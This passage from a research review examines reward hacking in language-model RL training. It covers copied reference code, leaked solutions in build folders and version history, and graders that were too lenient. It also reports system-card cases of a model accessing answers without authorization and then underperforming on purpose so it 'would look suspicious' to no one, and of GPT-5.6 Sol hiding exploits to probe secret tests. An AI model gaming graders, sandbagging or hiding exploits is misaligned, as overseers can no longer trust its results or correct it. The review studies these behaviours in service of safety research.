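In the planned analysis, pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.093). Ozer and Nti then looked at the two kinds of pressure separately. Among the three models that cheated, the message about failure raised the rate from 68 to 86 percent, while the shutdown threat barely changed it, at 67 percent. They chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Roth and colleagues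 also found that threats of replacement had little effect, and Claude and Gemini exploited less under such pressure.

The failures in this experiment existed only in the prompt. In ordinary training, a new rollout contains no record of earlier ones, so a plateau doesn't by itself put this kind of pressure on the model. But a long rollout can contain its own failures. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models submit repeatedly, with feedback after each failed attempt, raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent. Repeated submissions also gave the models more chances to cheat, so the failures may not be the only cause of the increase.

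One added sentence affected cheating far more than pressure did. Ozer and Nti told the models that the written specification took priority over a contradictory test and that they should report the conflict. None of seven models cheated in 280 runs with this sentence, whereas five of them had cheated in 88 percent of the comparable runs without it. The tests were still impossible to pass honestly, so the earlier cheating depended on how the models interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

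*Why do models task-game?*, the 2026 study that introduced the type-error task, likewise found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit. A high cheating rate on impossible tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model cheated because it lacked the capability to solve them.

### What the DeepSeek comparison leaves open

The gap in exploit rate between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero that *EvalSafetyGap* cites comes from Thaman's benchmark. The two models share an architecture and pretraining. R1-Zero completed slightly more tasks (81.2 percent, against 77.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3), so lower ability on these tasks can't explain its much higher exploit rate.

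Ability and exploitation are only loosely connected in other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 percent, and no recorded exploits on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 was almost as successful, at 87.9 percent, but used exploits in 11.8 percent of cases.

The DeepSeek comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models' entire post-training differed. V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit graders, or supervised fine-tuning may have made V3 less likely to do so. Thaman treats the gap as strong evidence of an association, but not as a clean test of one cause.

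This benchmark also can't show whether the exploits are connected to a plateau. R1-Zero could have learned to exploit while its honest reward was flat or while it was still rising, and it might behave the same way in the benchmark in either case. To tell which happened, researchers need records of honest reward and exploitation from the training run.

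## Reports from large training runs

Few developers publish records of honest reward and exploitation over a whole training run. More often, a paper about a new model mentions exploits among the things that went wrong. Nobody planted the flaws behind these exploits, and the developers were trying to produce a useful model. But a team that finds an exploit usually fixes the grader without repeating the run on easier tasks for comparison. Teams also choose what to disclose, so a run may have had many exploits even if the paper mentions none.

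### A small model that copied the reference program

*Kevin* describes training a model to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. In each task, the model was given a working program that used PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and asked to write a faster replacement in the lower-level language CUDA. The reward was 0.3 plus the kernel's speed relative to the PyTorch program if the kernel was correct, and zero otherwise.

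In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often returned the PyTorch program instead of a working kernel. It either copied the code directly or wrote a broken kernel that fell back on PyTorch when it failed. The model never learned the task. The team attributes this to the task being too hard for the model, and adds that normalizing rewards by the group's standard deviation reinforced the copies disproportionately. They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters.

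The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. *Kevin* gives no exploit rates for either model, and the final setup combined the larger model with stricter checks, so it is unclear how much the extra ability helped.

The scoring rule suggests that ability was only part of the problem. A copy of the PyTorch program is correct and runs at the same speed as the original, so it scores 1.3, while an honest kernel that runs at half that speed scores 0.8. After training, the 32-billion-parameter model produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch in only 15 percent of its attempts at new tasks, even with eight rounds of revision per attempt. Based on the published averages, its best kernel per attempt would score about 0.54, up from 0.11 before training. Bottman and Oblomkov's ratio of honest reward to exploit reward would then have risen from about 0.09 to 0.41, which is far below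 1, so without the checks copying would still have scored higher.

The larger model also found exploits of its own. Some tasks asked it to merge several operations into one kernel, where most of the possible gain lay in a computationally heavy operation such as a convolution. The model merged the simple operations and left the convolution in PyTorch. This resembles the selective cheating that group-relative training favors, but it happened within a single program, where the model did the easy part as asked and skipped the hard part. The team responded by giving zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

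### Two plateaus in the same project

The 32-billion-parameter model's reward leveled off within 50 steps when it had one attempt per task. The team blamed the lack of feedback, since a kernel that failed only because of a single syntax error received no reward. They then let the model revise its kernels after seeing error messages and timings, and reward climbed steadily over 40 steps.

With eight rounds of revision, both models solved 82 percent of 100 new tasks. The best kernels from the model trained with feedback averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, against 0.85 for the other model. When each model made 128 separate attempts without revision, the model trained with feedback averaged 0.65 and the other 0.70. Training with feedback therefore made the model better at using feedback, but not clearly better at writing a fast kernel in a single attempt. Feedback partly changed the task, as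 longer responses did in ScaleRL, so the rise doesn't prove that the first plateau was below the ceiling for single attempts.

Reward also leveled off quickly when the team trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy tasks. They attribute this plateau to overfitting to one level of difficulty. It might have been a useful contrast with the small model's copying, but *Kevin* doesn't report how often either model hacked while its reward was flat.

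### Leaked solutions in a larger run

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report exploit rates in *MACO-RL*. They trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of agent task at once, including bug repair, command-line work and office tasks. In one environment, CodeWorld, the agent reads a requirements document and adds a feature to existing software, often by editing many files. It earns reward only if every required test passes.

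Some environments contained the solution. In CodeWorld, agents found finished code in build folders, package archives and caches, and copied it into place. In bug-repair tasks, they looked up the official fix in the project's version history.

In one early run, 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld trajectories (complete rollouts) contained such exploits, but among trajectories that earned reward the share was 42.84 percent. Exploiting trajectories were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as the others. That ratio follows from the two percentages alone, while the success rates themselves depend on how many trajectories earned reward overall:

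| All trajectories that earned reward | Exploiting trajectories that earned reward | Other trajectories that earned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 7% |
| 20% | 69% | 13% |
| 28.8% | 100% | 19% |

The last row is the upper limit, because exploits can't succeed more than 100 percent of the time. At least 71 percent of trajectories therefore earned no reward, so there was still plenty left to gain.

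About one in eight rollouts contained an exploit, well below the half at which *SimHack* places onset. But training reinforces successful rollouts, and about three in seven of those contained an exploit.

The exploits' share of the reinforcement could have been higher or lower than 42.84 percent. Zhang and colleagues calculate a rollout's advantage by taking its reward and subtracting the average reward of the other seven rollouts in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. An exploit that is the only success in its group has an advantage of 1, while each success in a half-successful group has an advantage of 0.57. If all the rewarded exploits were lone successes and all the honest successes came from half-successful groups, exploits would receive about 57 percent of the total positive advantage. If all eight rollouts in a group copied the leaked code, each would have an advantage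 of 0. Zhang and colleagues don't break the exploits down by task difficulty, so the actual share is unknown.

CodeWorld was hard. A screening model failed all eight attempts on about 83 percent of its usable tasks. The share was about 60 percent for the bug-repair tasks, where exploits also appeared, and 44 percent for the command-line tasks, for which Zhang and colleagues describe no such exploits. This ordering fits the idea that exploits are more common where honest success is rare. However, CodeWorld and the bug-repair environment were built around existing software, so they were also the most likely to contain answers the model could find.

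The method of choosing tasks could strengthen an exploit further. Zhang and colleagues reserve a fixed share of training for unsolved tasks. After its first success, a task moves permanently into a second pool, where the sampler favors tasks with a success rate near one in four. A task solved once in eight attempts gets about 80 times the weight of a task solved every time. If the first success comes from a copied solution, the task moves to the second pool as though the policy had begun to learn it, and the policy gets more chances to repeat the exploit. The effect weakens once copying always works, because the sampler gives little weight to tasks that are solved every time. It is unclear whether the early run with the leaks used this sampler.

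The sampler also makes the reward curve harder to read. Because it keeps selecting harder tasks, average training reward can stay flat while the policy is still improving and has reached neither a capability limit nor a task ceiling. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues expected little growth in reward on three of the four kinds of task in a later run of 200 steps, and they used separate benchmarks to track progress. All four benchmark scores ended above their starting values, though each had peaked at step 130 or 150.

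Meanwhile, progress on unsolved tasks was slow. In a comparison that began with 2,559 unsolved CodeWorld tasks, 25 steps of training produced a first success on 33 of them with uniform sampling and on 15 with the new sampler. The new sampler still had the higher benchmark score, 42.87 against 39.78 percent, but the difference is within the margin of error. A policy that can copy a leaked answer can earn reward on an unsolved task without first learning to solve it.

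The office tasks failed in a different way. A judging model was too lenient toward malformed tool calls, and one trajectory earned full reward even though the system had rejected 90 of its calls. Two steps later, rejected calls appeared in all 256 office trajectories used for training, and reward collapsed. Zhang and colleagues had to restart from earlier checkpoints three times, with successively stricter rules, before training remained stable. The malformed calls spread because the grading was lenient, not as a way around a task that was too hard.

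### Exploits in newer frontier models

Developers also describe exploits in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany new models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, collects several such cases.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos system card describes a case in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a policy hid its exploits this way during training, its reward could level off below the grader's maximum, and its reward curve would look like that of an honest policy with limited ability.

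The rates in the cards mostly measure how often models think about the grader, not how often they cheat. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5 percent of them. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to hack, and this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward, so some of that reward depended on attention to the grader. However, such attention could also help with legitimate work, such as finding out what format an answer needs.

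METR, an outside research group that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected a higher cheating rate for Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Højmark and colleagues don't connect any of these cases to repeated failure or a plateau. The cases are good evidence that exploitation has not disappeared as models have become more capable, but they don't show whether the models learned it on tasks they couldn't do.

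### From exploits to a general pursuit of reward

A policy that learns an exploit on a hard task may use it only on that task, or it may learn something broader, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call this broader tendency *reward-seeking* and define it by how far a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. An exploit such as copying code from a build folder doesn't require such beliefs.

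To measure reward-seeking, researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers one coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader over users. The documents describe opposite preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

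Checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, sided with the grader more as the run progressed, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The model's preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

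| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that this run made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. But the comparison is between earlier and later checkpoints and doesn't separate hard tasks from easy ones, so the added reward-seeking could have come from tasks where o3 was stuck, tasks where it was improving, or both.

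Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had been trained to hack rewards. It shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so learning to cheat on tests went along with a much broader sensitivity to graders. The researchers also cite earlier studies, including a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on overt hacking increased misbehavior on unfamiliar prompts. Neither result establishes that exploits learned on a capability-limited plateau generalize more than exploits learned elsewhere. Testing this would require training the same exploit in two runs, one with tasks the model could rarely solve and one with tasks it usually solved, and then giving both models the same test of reward-seeking.

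Reward-seeking also doesn't always grow. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the method used on o3 with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in too many ways to tell why the results disagree.

*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a mathematical toy model, proposes that training on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than the alternatives and still dominate if training is diverse enough. An exploit that works on every problem has a similar advantage over solutions that each work on only one. For example, a habit of asking what the grader checks could be useful in many environments, while knowing where one project keeps its build folder helps only in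 that project. The toy model shows that the argument is coherent, but not how much diversity a real run would need.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its question is why traits spread, which is separate from whether honest reward stopped at a capability limit or a task ceiling. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a fixed set of prompts, it can be written as

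change in average trait level = Cov(*s*, *w*),

where *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait and *w* is the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. The trait spreads when the responses that show it gain more probability than the others, even if the grader never rewards the trait itself. In the paper's simulations, the equation tracked the trait closely over repeated GRPO updates. A trait that no response showed could not spread, however strong its association with reward.

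The equation suggests where reward-seeking could spread during training. Suppose that 10% of rollouts look for the grader's files, and that on a hard task 50% of those rollouts earn reward, compared with 5% of the others. Looking for the files is then correlated with reward, so updates on that task make it more common. If the policy always solves a task, every rollout earns the same reward, so updates on that task alone make the behavior neither more nor less common.
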